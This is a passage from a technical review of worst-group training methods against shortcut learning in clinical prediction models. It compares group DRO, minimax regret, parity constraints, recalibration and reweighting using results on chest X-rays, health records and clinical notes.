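Cases that conflict with the shortcut tend to have low margins, but splitting at the median cannot isolate them, because a group with 1% of the data makes up at most 2% of the low-margin half. The refitting and selection still use group labels. Wang and colleagues choose a network only after refitting, because the one that does best before is not always the best afterwards. They report an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for earlier methods with the same access to labels, on benchmarks that include no clinical data. They took the earlier figures from published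 papers, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gain.

### Choosing settings when rare cases are few

Methods that train without group labels usually still need them for tuning. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, mean worst-group test accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO, 15.6 for ERM and 19.7 for Just Train Twice.

Yang and colleagues found a simple substitute, which is to choose the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class. This requires only the diagnosis. They applied several rules to decide when to stop training, and measured how far each fell short of the best possible stopping point. The table gives the loss of worst-group accuracy in percentage points:

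| Stop at the highest | CheXpert X-rays | Clinical notes | CelebA | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Mean accuracy over classes | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| AUC | 10.4 | 10.0 | 12.2 | 8.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 30.9 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 15.0 |

The rule works well when a disease is rare and the model misses it in every kind of patient, because the worst group then belongs to the worst class. It can fail when the worst group is a small part of its class. Suppose 80% of patients with a pneumothorax have a drain. Model A detects 95% of these cases and 40% of those without a drain, while model B detects 85% and 75%. Overall, A detects 84% of pneumothoraces and B detects 83%. If both models are more accurate on healthy patients than on pneumothoraces, the rule selects A, which misses most cases without a drain. CelebA has a similar imbalance,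 since only 6% of the blond people in its training set are men, and the rule lost more there than on the two clinical datasets.

Delzer and Bender tested what happens when even a validation set with group labels contains very few rare cases. They used five image datasets:

- Squares consists of artificial images. The label is the brightness of a small square, and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background.
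- CelebA Smiling has a watermark whose opacity goes with smiling.
- CelebA Blond has gender as the spurious feature, as in the usual benchmark.
- Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases. They come from two hospitals whose images differ in colour.
- Follicles contains ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. The spurious feature is their size.

Apart from Follicles, each dataset had 800 training and 200 validation images, and each rare group made up 1% of them. That left eight training images and two validation images per rare group. The symmetric versions had a rare group in each class and the asymmetric versions had only one. The researchers started from networks trained with ERM and tried to correct them, so group DRO did not train from scratch as it normally does. In the table of worst-group test accuracies, "found groups" are groups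 identified by an automated analysis of heat maps:

| | ERM | Last layer refitted | Group DRO | Group DRO, found groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 49.0% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 56.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 40.8% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | – |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | – |
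| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | – |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 38.6% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7–70.8% | 66.7% | 59.3% |

For Follicles, refitting reached 70.8% with the true groups and 66.7% with the found ones. Group DRO with the true groups improved on ERM on eight of the nine datasets, but the gains on CelebA Blond were tiny.

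To find groups, the researchers made a heat map of the influential pixels in each image and clustered similar maps. A person then had to inspect the clusters, because fully automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels. The labels were nearly perfect for Squares. For symmetric Smiling, only 20% of the images assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there, and for the datasets marked with a dash, the labels were too poor to use. On Camelyon17, the clusters sometimes reflected a black bar covering part of a few images rather than the colour difference between hospitals.

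For symmetric Smiling, group DRO did far better with bad group labels (40.8%) than with correct ones (4.8%). Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals to unreliable tuning. They chose each model by its average accuracy over the four groups on validation data, and when a rare group has only two images, a single image changes that average by 12.5 points. A network that is right about half of a rare group has a one-in-four chance of classifying both images correctly and so appearing perfect on that group. Among 20 such networks, at least one would almost certainly do so if their results were independent.

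The study's most consistent method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, needs no group labels. It alters each image until the network's prediction changes, and an expert judges whether the true class has changed too. If it has not, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. This method had the highest average accuracy over groups in six of the nine datasets. However, a network trained on balanced data stood in for the expert, so the method had information that the others lacked.

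The worst-class rule would not have helped in these experiments. In the symmetric datasets, a network that relied entirely on the spurious feature would classify about 98% of each class correctly, only two points below a perfect network. The rule avoids the noise of tiny groups by pooling them with larger ones, but this also hides the tiny groups' errors. A hospital that suspects a particular shortcut therefore needs to collect validation cases in which the shortcut fails. With 64 such cases, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of five points.

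## Choosing which group counts as worst off

Group DRO gives most weight to the group with the highest average loss. That isn't always the group the model serves worst, because the loss also depends on how common the outcome is. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, used records of 212,140 Stanford patients to train a model with ERM that predicts, at admission, who will die in hospital. The table gives their death rates and AUCs by age, along with the loss that follows from each death rate alone:

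| Age | Died in hospital | Loss from the death rate alone | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 0.69% | 0.041 | 0.73 |
| 30–45 | 0.61% | 0.037 | 0.89 |
| 45–55 | 1.79% | 0.090 | 0.82 |
| 55–65 | 2.51% | 0.117 | 0.82 |
| 65–75 | 2.91% | 0.132 | 0.79 |
| 75–90 | 4.08% | 0.170 | 0.73 |

The third column is the entropy of the outcome, $H(\pi) = -\pi\ln\pi-(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)$, which is the average loss of a model that gives every patient the death rate $\pi$ of their age group. With few exceptions, the trained model's losses followed the order of the death rates, and they were almost unrelated to the AUCs. The oldest patients are worst off by loss but tie with the youngest by AUC. The two groups also have similar calibration errors, of 0.68 and 0.63 percentage points, but only 0.69% of the youngest patients die, so an error of that size matters far more for them.

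Even the best possible model would have a higher loss in some groups than in others. Suppose that, at any age, 90% of patients who will die and 10% of those who won't have a warning sign, and that a model uses this sign to calculate each patient's risk correctly. Its loss is 0.027 for patients aged 30–45 and 0.104 for those aged 75–90. The AUC is 0.9 in both groups, and no model using the same sign could do better in either. Group DRO would still give the older patients more weight, as if the model served them badly.

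### Adjusting for incidence or steering by AUC

Pfohl and colleagues tried subtracting the entropy due to incidence from each group's loss before updating the group weights. They call the result the marginal-baselined loss:

$$q_g^{\text{new}} \propto q_g \exp\big(\eta_q\,[L_g - H(\pi_g)]\big)$$

This assumes that groups with the same adjusted loss are equally well served, which is only roughly true. A rare outcome has little entropy, so even perfect predictions cannot bring the adjusted loss far below zero, and the correction can overshoot. In the example with the warning sign, the adjusted losses are −0.01 for the younger group and −0.07 for the older one, so the younger group now counts as worst off.

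They also tried using the AUC to choose the weights:

$$q_g^{\text{new}} \propto q_g \exp\big(\eta_q\,[1-\text{AUC}_g]\big)$$

The model still learns from the weighted loss, because training on the AUC alone would produce a model that ranks patients but doesn't give them calibrated risks. Comparing groups by AUC assumes that every group can reach the same AUC. This assumption fails for a group whose members all have similar risks, since even perfect risk predictions would give a low AUC. Rare outcomes also make the AUC hard to estimate during training. A random batch of 512 Stanford patients, the size used in the study, would contain about 59 people aged 18–30 and on average 0.4 deaths among them. Most batches would therefore include no deaths in that group, and its AUC could not be calculated.

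Neither adjustment consistently improved on ERM in the study. Both adjustments also make sense only for groups that contain both outcomes, such as age bands. In a group of patients with a pneumothorax and no drain, the incidence is 100%, the entropy is zero and the AUC is undefined.

### Minimising regret

Incidence is only one reason why a group may be hard to predict. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, split a group's expected loss into two parts:

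$$L_g(f) = H(Y\mid X,g) + E_{X\mid g}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y\mid X,g)\,\|\,f(X)\big)\big]$$

The entropy term is the uncertainty that remains given everything in the patient's record, and no model can remove it. The other term measures how far the model's predictions are from the group's true risks, and is zero only if they match.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose to minimise only the part that a model can change. A group's regret is its loss minus the loss of the best available model for that group alone, and the objective is

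$$\min_f \max_g \Big[L_g(f)-\min_{f'}L_g(f')\Big].$$

To see the difference, take two groups of patients. In group B, half the patients have the outcome and nothing in their records predicts it, so the best a model can do is predict 50% for everyone. In group A, the model could still improve. The weights below start equal and go through ten updates with a step size of 1, with the losses held fixed:

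| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Current loss | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Lowest possible loss | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Regret | 0.20 | 0 |
| Weight if updates use the loss | 5% | 95% |
| Weight if updates use the regret | 88% | 12% |

Plain group DRO spends nearly all its effort on the group that cannot be improved.

Group DRO can also choose a worse model. Agarwal and Zhang consider two sets of measurements. Every value in the first set is 0.1, and the second set is half zeros and half ones, with a mean of 0.5. Both sets must be described by the same number, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error. Group DRO picks 0.6 because that lowers the loss on the second set from 0.29 to 0.26, even though it raises the loss on the first from 0.04 to 0.25. Choosing 0.6 gives a worst regret of 0.21, compared with 0.03 for choosing 0.3.

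Regret can mislead too. In another of their examples there are three possible models, shown here with 0.01 for a quantity that they leave as an arbitrary small number:

| | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Model C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects model B, which more than doubles the loss in group 2 to lower the loss in group 1 by 0.01. Group DRO selects model C, and Agarwal and Zhang agree that this is arguably the right choice. Minimax regret has trouble here because it compares each model's loss in group 1 with model A's, which no model can match without failing group 2.

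Minimax regret requires the lowest achievable loss in each group, which is hard to estimate for a small group. The estimate has to come from held-out cases, because a flexible network can memorise the group's training data. The lowest training loss is then zero, so regret on the training data equals the loss and the method becomes group DRO. The two methods also coincide when all patients within each group have the same label, as in the groups formed by drain and diagnosis, because a model that always predicts that label has no loss in that group.

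Low regret does not prove that a group is well served. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, note that pulse oximeters overestimated blood oxygen in patients from ethnic minorities during the Covid-19 pandemic, which delayed their treatment. If the size of the error varies unpredictably from patient to patient, even the best model will predict poorly from these readings. Regret does not count this poor performance, because no model could avoid it with the same readings, although a better device would fix it.

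### Minimax fairness and equal error rates

Minimising the worst group's loss is also an ethical principle, known as minimax fairness. Martinez and colleagues add that the model must be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other available model is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. They call this avoiding unnecessary harm. In the example with groups A and B, this condition would require lowering group A's loss to 0.20, provided this did not raise group B's loss. Minimax fairness still allows a model to perform much worse for a better-off group in return for a tiny improvement for the worst-off one.

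Parity is a different ideal, under which a model performs equally well in every group, for example with the same sensitivity for men and women. If performance is measured by loss, a model that achieves parity gives no group a lower loss than the minimax model does. Suppose a model has the same loss $r$ in every group. The minimax model has the lowest possible worst-group loss, so its loss is at most $r$ in every group. This result need not hold for other measures, and a model with equal sensitivity in all groups could still detect more cases in the worst group than the minimax model does.

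Martinez and colleagues tested both approaches on notes from intensive care, predicting death in eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and outcome. They then adjusted their minimax model to bring the groups' accuracies closer together:

| | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
| Minimax model | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
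| Minimax model after equalising | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

Equalising narrowed the gap by a third without helping the worst group. The average fell by almost four points.

Mittelstadt and colleagues call this levelling down, and they illustrate it with a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases in Black patients than in white patients. Suppose it detects 60% of cases in Black patients and 80% in white patients, and 1,000 people in each group will develop the disease. A developer can raise sensitivity for Black patients by flagging more doubtful cases, but this also produces more false alarms. If the false alarms seem acceptable only up to a sensitivity of 70%, the change finds 100 more cancers. Parity then requires lowering sensitivity for white patients to 70%, which misses 100 cancers the model would have caught and does not help Black patients. It could help them if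 the hospital had a fixed number of screening places, because a place taken from one group could then go to the other.

Levelling down happens because developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies the equality constraint. Changing the model's least certain predictions reduces accuracy least, so the most accurate way to reach equality is to raise these predictions in one group and lower them in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues observed this pattern in two widely used fairness toolkits, on non-medical data. If a report gives only the gap between groups, readers can't see the pattern, because the gap looks the same whether one group gained or the other lost.

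Defenders of parity have several replies, which Mittelstadt and colleagues describe and criticise. Strict egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself, even when removing it benefits nobody. Most egalitarians are pluralists who also value welfare, so they can say that the levelled-down model is better in one respect and still reject it overall. Others value equality for its effects, such as less stigma and less conflict between groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues answer that levelling down can itself cause stigma and weaken solidarity, and that fairness researchers don't collect the evidence needed to justify it. This answer seems right for medicine, because someone who would accept 100 missed cancers for the sake of social benefits should at least be able to show that the benefits exist.

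Equal error rates also conflict with treating patients according to their risk. Pfohl and colleagues note that sensitivity at a fixed cut-off depends on how common the outcome is, even when calibration is maintained. The earlier example of doubtful X-rays showed this for two groups with different prevalences. Equal sensitivity would require different cut-offs for the two groups, so a doctor might treat one patient and send home another with the same risk.

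Mittelstadt and colleagues accept parity measures as a warning that a model may be harming one group more than another. They prefer to choose a model by a minimum standard, such as a sensitivity that every group must reach. Making one group worse off does not help a model meet that standard.

### What worst-group accuracy hides

When groups combine an attribute with the label, accuracy within a group of ill patients is simply sensitivity, and within a group of healthy patients it is specificity. Worst-group accuracy therefore says how many ill people a model finds, but not how many of the people it flags are ill. Yang and colleagues found that, across models, higher worst-group accuracy tended to go with lower worst-case precision, which is the precision for whichever label has the lowest. The CheXpert X-rays from Stanford are an example:

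| | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 50.2% | 74.5% |
| Average accuracy | 86.9% | 78.9% |
| Worst-case precision | 37.6% | 28.3% |
| Expected calibration error | 8.6% | 21.1% |
| AUC | 0.848 | 0.860 |

The rare label in this dataset is "no finding", which applies to about a tenth of the images. Precision for this label is the share of X-rays called clear that really are clear. We can estimate the results for 1,000 X-rays from the average and balanced accuracies. ERM correctly identifies about 55 of the 100 clear X-rays, but also calls about 86 of the 900 that show disease clear. With group DRO, these numbers rise to about 79 and 190. Group DRO therefore improves worst-group accuracy but misses disease in more than twice as many patients.

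The AUC hardly changed, which suggests that group DRO mostly moved the predictions relative to the 50% cut-off and only slightly improved the ranking of patients. Lowering the ERM model's cut-off for "no finding" might have achieved much of the same gain.

### Acting on a predicted risk

Reweighting distorts predicted risks in a way that one can calculate. Martinez and colleagues derive the best possible predictor for any fixed set of group weights. If the groups are simply the ill and the healthy, with weights $w_1$ and $w_0$, it follows that

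$$\frac{\text{predicted odds}}{\text{true odds}} = \frac{w_1}{w_0}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

With a prevalence of 10% and equal weights, the model multiplies everyone's odds by 9:

| True risk | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| 2.7% | 20% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 69% |

A doctor who starts a treatment when the risk exceeds 20% accepts, at that threshold, four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. With the reweighted model, the same rule starts treatment at a true risk of 2.7%, where there are 36 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. This error does not show up in the AUC. When Yang and colleagues predicted death from clinical notes, group DRO raised the expected calibration error from 2.1% to 22.2%, while the AUC fell only from 0.853 to 0.850.

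Yang and colleagues did not test whether recalibration would fix this. If reweighting changed only the balance between ill and healthy patients, the usual correction for prevalence restores the correct risks. But group DRO's weights change during training, and a regularised network doesn't reach the theoretical optimum, so it is safer to fit the correction to held-out patients from the hospital that will use the model.

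A single correction is not enough when the risk also depends on the attribute. Suppose a model gives equal weight to the four groups formed by hospital and pneumonia in the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai images. An X-ray whose findings are equally likely with and without pneumonia then gets a predicted risk of 50% at either hospital. The true risk is 1.2% at NIH and 34.2% at Mount Sinai. A correction fitted to the pooled images would change both predictions to 10.3%, which is more than eight times the true risk at NIH and less than a third of the true risk at Mount Sinai. Each hospital needs its own correction and has to update it when the prevalence changes.

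Recalibration can also undo the apparent gain. In the example with a prevalence of 10%, correcting the odds turns a predicted risk of 50% back into 10%. A doctor who kept the 50% cut-off would again miss most of the ill patients whom reweighting had brought above it. The cut-off should instead reflect the relative harm of a missed case and an unnecessary treatment, and be applied to calibrated risks. The remaining benefit is any improvement in how the model ranks patients, which recalibration does not change as long as it preserves their order.

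Doctors also need to know whether the predicted risks are accurate within each group, and checking this takes more data than most hospitals have. Even in the Stanford records, only about 170 patients aged 18–30 died.

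## Results of worst-group training on clinical data

Two large comparisons of worst-group training on clinical data reached different results, mainly because they grouped patients and measured success differently. Pfohl and colleagues found that almost no method beat ERM on health records, while Yang and colleagues report that group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 33 percentage points on one collection of chest X-rays. Both studies tested their models on patients from the training hospitals, so neither measured how well a model would do at a new hospital.

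### Demographic groups in health records

Pfohl and colleagues studied five prediction tasks. Three used the Stanford records from the previous section to predict at admission who would die in hospital, stay at least seven days, or return within 30 days of discharge. The other two used data from the first 48 hours in intensive care to predict death in hospital, with 21,139 patients from MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston hospital, and 30,680 from eICU. The researchers grouped patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity, one attribute at a time, and never by outcome.

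They compared ERM on all the data with four alternatives:

- a separate ERM model for each group
- ERM with equal sampling of the groups
- ERM with the stopping point and settings chosen by the worst group's loss or AUC
- group DRO in five variants, which were the ordinary version, two adjustments for group size, one for how common the outcome is, and one that uses the AUC to set the weights

For deaths at Stanford, ERM had an AUC of 0.827, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.81 to 0.83. There seemed to be room for improvement in some groups, since the AUC was 0.78 for men and 0.85 for women. Yet the alternatives rarely helped. The table lists the main exceptions, with calibration error in percentage points:

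| Method | Group | Change from ERM | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | Black patients | Calibration error −0.35 | −0.89 to −0.05 |
| Separate models | Aged 18–30 | Calibration error −0.30 | −0.52 to −0.06 |
| Separate models | Aged 30–45 | Calibration error −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.16 |
| ERM chosen by worst-group AUC | "Other" race or ethnicity | AUC +0.013 | 0.0025 to 0.027 |
| ERM chosen by worst-group AUC | Women | AUC +0.007 | 0.0002 to 0.015 |
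| Group DRO | Aged 75–90 | Calibration error −0.37 | −0.57 to −0.05 |

Choosing the ERM model by worst-group AUC also raised the overall AUC by about 0.007, but it made overall calibration worse. When patients were grouped by age, the interval for this gain was 0.0012 to 0.016. The interval printed for sex does not contain the estimate, so it must be a misprint.

Chance could explain many of these exceptions. The main comparison for this outcome covers six alternatives, 13 groups and three measures (AUC, loss and calibration error), which makes 234 intervals. If no method truly differed from ERM, about 2.5% of the intervals, or six, would still show an improvement. This is a rough guide because the intervals are not independent.

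Some of the calibration gains would matter if they are real. Separate models roughly halved the calibration error for patients aged 18–30, whose low death rate makes such errors matter most. But recalibrating the ERM model within each group might have achieved the same reduction, and the study did not include that comparison.

The five variants of group DRO gave similar results when the groups were based on sex or race. With age groups, group DRO increased the loss and the calibration error and lowered the AUC, especially for younger patients. These effects were largest for the variant steered by AUC and smallest for the one adjusted for incidence. This is consistent with the problem described in the previous section, that ordinary group DRO favours older patients simply because more of them die.

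Results were similar for the other tasks. For long stays, separate models and some group DRO variants improved overall calibration but did not lower the loss. For readmission, no method improved on ERM. In both intensive-care databases, ERM performed best overall, in the worst group and in each group separately, with few exceptions.

Pfohl and colleagues point out that they mostly trained flexible models on large datasets. Worst-group methods might help more with simpler models, smaller cohorts or much rarer groups. Grouping by one attribute at a time can also hide poor results for combined groups such as older Black women. Some estimates were also imprecise. The test set held a quarter of the Stanford patients, so it contained only about 42 deaths among those aged 18–30, and the interval for ERM's AUC in that group ran from 0.64 to 0.80. The study therefore cannot rule out a modest benefit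 for the youngest patients.

Tuning may also have put group DRO at a disadvantage. The researchers reused the learning rate, network size and dropout (a form of regularisation) that had worked best for ERM, and tuned only the settings specific to group DRO, the sampling and the stopping rule. Sagawa and colleagues had found that group DRO can need much stronger regularisation than ERM usually does. Stopping by worst-group performance, one of the options, would have partly compensated for this.

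### When "GroupDRO" means balancing the diagnoses

Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random settings and trained the best one three times. Four of the datasets are clinical. In MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the label is "no finding" and the attribute combines race and sex. In the clinical notes dataset, the label is death in hospital and the attribute is sex. These three datasets have only natural imbalances. In CXRMultisite, the researchers created the correlation between pneumonia and hospital by discarding cases.

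The paper's main results assume that nobody has recorded the attributes. Group DRO then has only the labels from which to form groups, so with two labels it minimises

$$\max\{L_{y=0}(\theta),\; L_{y=1}(\theta)\}.$$

When the groups in group DRO are the diagnoses, training prioritises whichever diagnosis the model predicts worse. It does not use race, sex or hospital, and the researchers use these attributes only afterwards, to calculate worst-group accuracy on the test data. The method still appears as "GroupDRO" in the published tables, but "class DRO" describes it better.

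The main table lists these figures:

| | ERM | Class DRO |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 74.7% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6% | 67.4% |
| Clinical notes | 80.4% | 83.7% |
| CXRMultisite | 50.1% | 59.2% |

The figures for the notes and CXRMultisite are probably not worst-group accuracies. The paper also gives a summary and detailed tables for runs in which the validation set had attributes, and the summary conflicts with the tables for the same two datasets. On the notes, for example, the summary lists CVaR DRO at 65.6%, but the detailed table shows that it predicted survival for every patient, so its worst-group accuracy was zero. The summary figures for the notes are closer to the methods' AUCs, so they may be AUCs for the worst group.

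The detailed tables are a safer basis for comparison. In these runs, training used no attributes, but the researchers chose each model by its worst-group accuracy on validation data:

| | Share of rarer label | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, class DRO | AUC, ERM | AUC, class DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 40% | 68.5% | 67.4% | 0.855 | 0.851 |
| CheXpert | 10% | 41.7% | 75.1% | 0.854 | 0.863 |
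| Clinical notes | 10% | 24.2% | 62.6% | 0.852 | 0.851 |
| CXRMultisite | 2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.931 | 0.928 |

Class DRO did much better than ERM on CheXpert and the notes, but simpler ways of balancing the labels did about as well or better. On CheXpert, sampling both labels equally gave 73.0% and reweighting them gave 73.8%. On the notes, refitting the classifier on class-balanced data gave 73.1%, more than 10 percentage points above class DRO.

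The result for CXRMultisite shows what can go wrong when a method balances the diagnoses but ignores the shortcut. ERM labelled every patient as free of pneumonia. Class DRO stopped doing that, but the model it produced behaves almost exactly like a rule that every Boston patient has pneumonia and no Stanford patient does. The rule's results follow from the way the researchers built the dataset, in which 90% of the pneumonia cases come from Boston and 90% of the other cases from Stanford:

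| | "Boston means pneumonia" | Class DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90.2% |
| Mean accuracy over the two labels | 90% | 90.4% |
| Mean accuracy over the four groups | 50% | 50.2% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 0.0% |
| Share of flagged patients with pneumonia | 13.5% | 13.6% |

The rule is right for 90% of the cases with each label, so a method that uses only labels does little to discourage it. Group DRO also requires each patient's hospital, so that Stanford patients with pneumonia form a separate group.

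### Results with known attributes

In a further set of experiments, Yang and colleagues used the attributes in training, so group DRO could work on groups formed by attribute and label. They chose these models by their worst-group accuracy on the test set itself, which gives the best result each method could reach, not the result to expect in practice. ERM does not use attributes, so the difference between its two columns below reflects the choice of model, apart from variation between runs:

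| Worst-group accuracy | ERM, attributes unknown | Class DRO | ERM, attributes known | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 57.6% | 68.3% | 62.6% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.1% | 66.8% | 76.0% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 61.5% | 63.7% | 70.6% |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 73.1% | 69.1% | 78.6% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 74.7% | 50.2% | 74.5% |

Knowing the groups raised the result by 5 to 21 points on the four non-medical datasets but made no difference on CheXpert, even with the favourable way of choosing models. On CheXpert, balancing the two diagnoses worked as well as group DRO with 12 groups defined by race, sex and diagnosis.

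The likely reason is that race and sex barely predict the label in CheXpert, so a model gains little from using them as a shortcut and group DRO has little to correct. Yang and colleagues measured the association between attribute and label with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It was 0.03 in CheXpert, 0.15 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.01 in the notes, compared with 0.31 in CelebA and 0.87 in Waterbirds.

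ERM's worst-group accuracy on CheXpert is also unstable. It was 41.7% in the main results but 59.2% in another experiment in the same paper, with the same type of network and the same pretraining data. Across 11 combinations of network and pretraining, it ranged from 40.4% to 59.2%, while last-layer retraining with known groups ranged from 68.8% to 74.8%. Retraining therefore beat ERM in every combination, but the size of the advantage depended considerably on which ERM model was the baseline.

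### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

At Stanford, 2.1% of patients died. Pfohl and colleagues did not use the outcome to define their groups, so even if group DRO had given all the weight to the oldest patients, deaths would have made up only 4.1% of the weighted data. Class DRO can raise a rare outcome to half or more of the weighted data, which pushes a model to flag more patients as ill. Grouping by demographics alone has little of this effect.

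The measures differ too. Pfohl and colleagues used the AUC, the loss and the calibration, and flagging more patients can raise worst-group accuracy without improving any of these three.

Yang and colleagues' results for class DRO fit this explanation. Worst-group accuracy rose sharply on CheXpert and the notes, but the AUC barely changed. The expected calibration error rose from 5.0% to 22.0% on CheXpert and from 2.2% to 13.8% on the notes. But the AUCs cover all patients together, so they might not reflect better ranking within a small group.

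A rough calculation suggests how much of the gain ERM could have had from a different cut-off. Suppose that the scores for each label follow a bell curve of the same width. A model with ERM's AUC on CheXpert can then be right for about 77% of the cases with each label, if the cut-off is in the right place:

| Mean accuracy over the two labels | CheXpert | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, 50% cut-off | 70.0% | 62.4% |
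| ERM, best cut-off (estimated) | 77% | 77% |
| Class DRO, 50% cut-off | 79.3% | 74.4% |

On these estimates, moving the cut-off would have achieved most of the gain on CheXpert and exceeded the gain on the notes, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

Comparing MIMIC-CXR with CheXpert partly tests whether class imbalance explains the benefit of class DRO. The two datasets share the same label, attributes and processing, but the split between "no finding" and its opposite is about 40 to 60 in MIMIC-CXR and 10 to 90 in CheXpert. Class DRO helped only on CheXpert. The datasets also come from different hospitals, so other differences between them could also explain this result. Results on the notes, which are similarly imbalanced, also support the class-imbalance explanation.

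The studies therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. Grouping patients by race and sex brought no clear benefit in the Stanford records, and neither did adding race and sex to groups based on diagnosis in CheXpert. Most of the large gains on X-rays and notes came from balancing the labels.

It is less clear how each study's definition of groups affected its results. The obvious test would be to retrain group DRO on the Stanford records with groups that combine age and outcome, and to report both accuracy and AUC, but neither study did this. Differences in tuning are another possible explanation, since Yang and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately.

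### When the spurious correlation is strong

Balancing can do more than move the cut-off if the shortcut strongly predicts the label. Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *SpurCon*, used 36,679 CheXpert images to distinguish pneumothorax from "no finding". The spurious feature was a medical device, such as a chest drain. In the training data, about 98% of the images in each class belonged to one of the two device groups, while the test set was split equally between images with and without a device.

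Their method keeps a pretrained image encoder fixed and works in three steps:

1. An expert labels a few images with and without a device, spread evenly over the diagnoses. Every other training image gets the device label of the set whose average features it resembles more.
2. A small network learns to give images with the same diagnosis similar features. Pairs from the same patient that differ in the device count most, with a weight of 4. Pairs from the same patient with the same device label have a weight of 2, and other pairs with the same diagnosis have a weight of 1.
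3. A logistic regression predicts the diagnosis from the new features, with extra weight for the rarer groups.

An X-ray taken before a drain went in and one taken afterwards would be a pair with the highest weight. They show the same patient and, if the lung is still collapsed, the same diagnosis, so most of what separates them is the device. These were the results:

| | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | AUC |
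|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 35.6% | 63.9% | 0.690 |
| Logistic regression, groups reweighted | 71.0% | 80.0% | 0.888 |
| Just Train Twice | 57.3% | 71.1% | 0.787 |
| Last-layer retraining | 58.6% | 69.3% | 0.755 |
| SpurCon | 73.0% | 80.7% | 0.889 |

Reweighting alone raised the AUC by almost 0.2. Changing the cut-off does not affect the AUC, so the model must have ranked patients better, presumably because it stopped relying on devices. Reweighting also accounts for 35.4 of SpurCon's 37.4-point gain in worst-group accuracy, so the new features added only 2 points. The low figures for Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining are hard to interpret, because Nadir and colleagues tested these two methods on a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, whereas the other three rows use an encoder pretrained on medical images. The comparison does not include group DRO.

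Devices are a natural shortcut, but 98% is an extreme share. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the NIH test set. At a hospital with a share closer to 80%, a model trained with ERM would have more exceptions to learn from, and reweighting would probably help less.

Reweighting was less successful on ISIC 2020, a set of 32,692 skin images in which the label is malignancy and the spurious feature is a ruler in the picture. Logistic regression had an average accuracy of 98.2% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Reweighting raised worst-group accuracy to 58.6% but lowered average accuracy to 74.8%. It also reduced the AUC from 0.863 to 0.835, which means the model ranked patients less accurately overall.

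### Separating disease features from the shortcut

Rebalancing reduces the reward for using a shortcut but does not remove the shortcut from the network's features. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested whether doing both works better. They used three datasets:

| | Training images | Test images | Label | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
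| CheXpert | 100,014 | 2,183 | Pleural effusion | Patient's sex |
| Retinal scans | 59,756 | 500 | Eye disease | Artificial |
| Handwritten digits | 39,980 | 6,693 | 0–4 or 5–9 | Thin or thick writing |

Sex is a natural attribute, but the researchers also varied the strength of the correlations in training. They set out to address cases where a correlation is positive in the training data but negative in the test data, so a model that relies on it does worse than one that ignores it.

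Feature disentanglement divides the network's features into two parts. One part, $z_1$, has to predict the disease and the other, $z_2$, the shortcut. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2),$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the average loss on the two predictions and $D$ measures how strongly the two sets of features depend on each other. Müller and Berens compared three choices of $D$. They also tried adversarial training, which Kumar and colleagues had used against the bandage shortcut.

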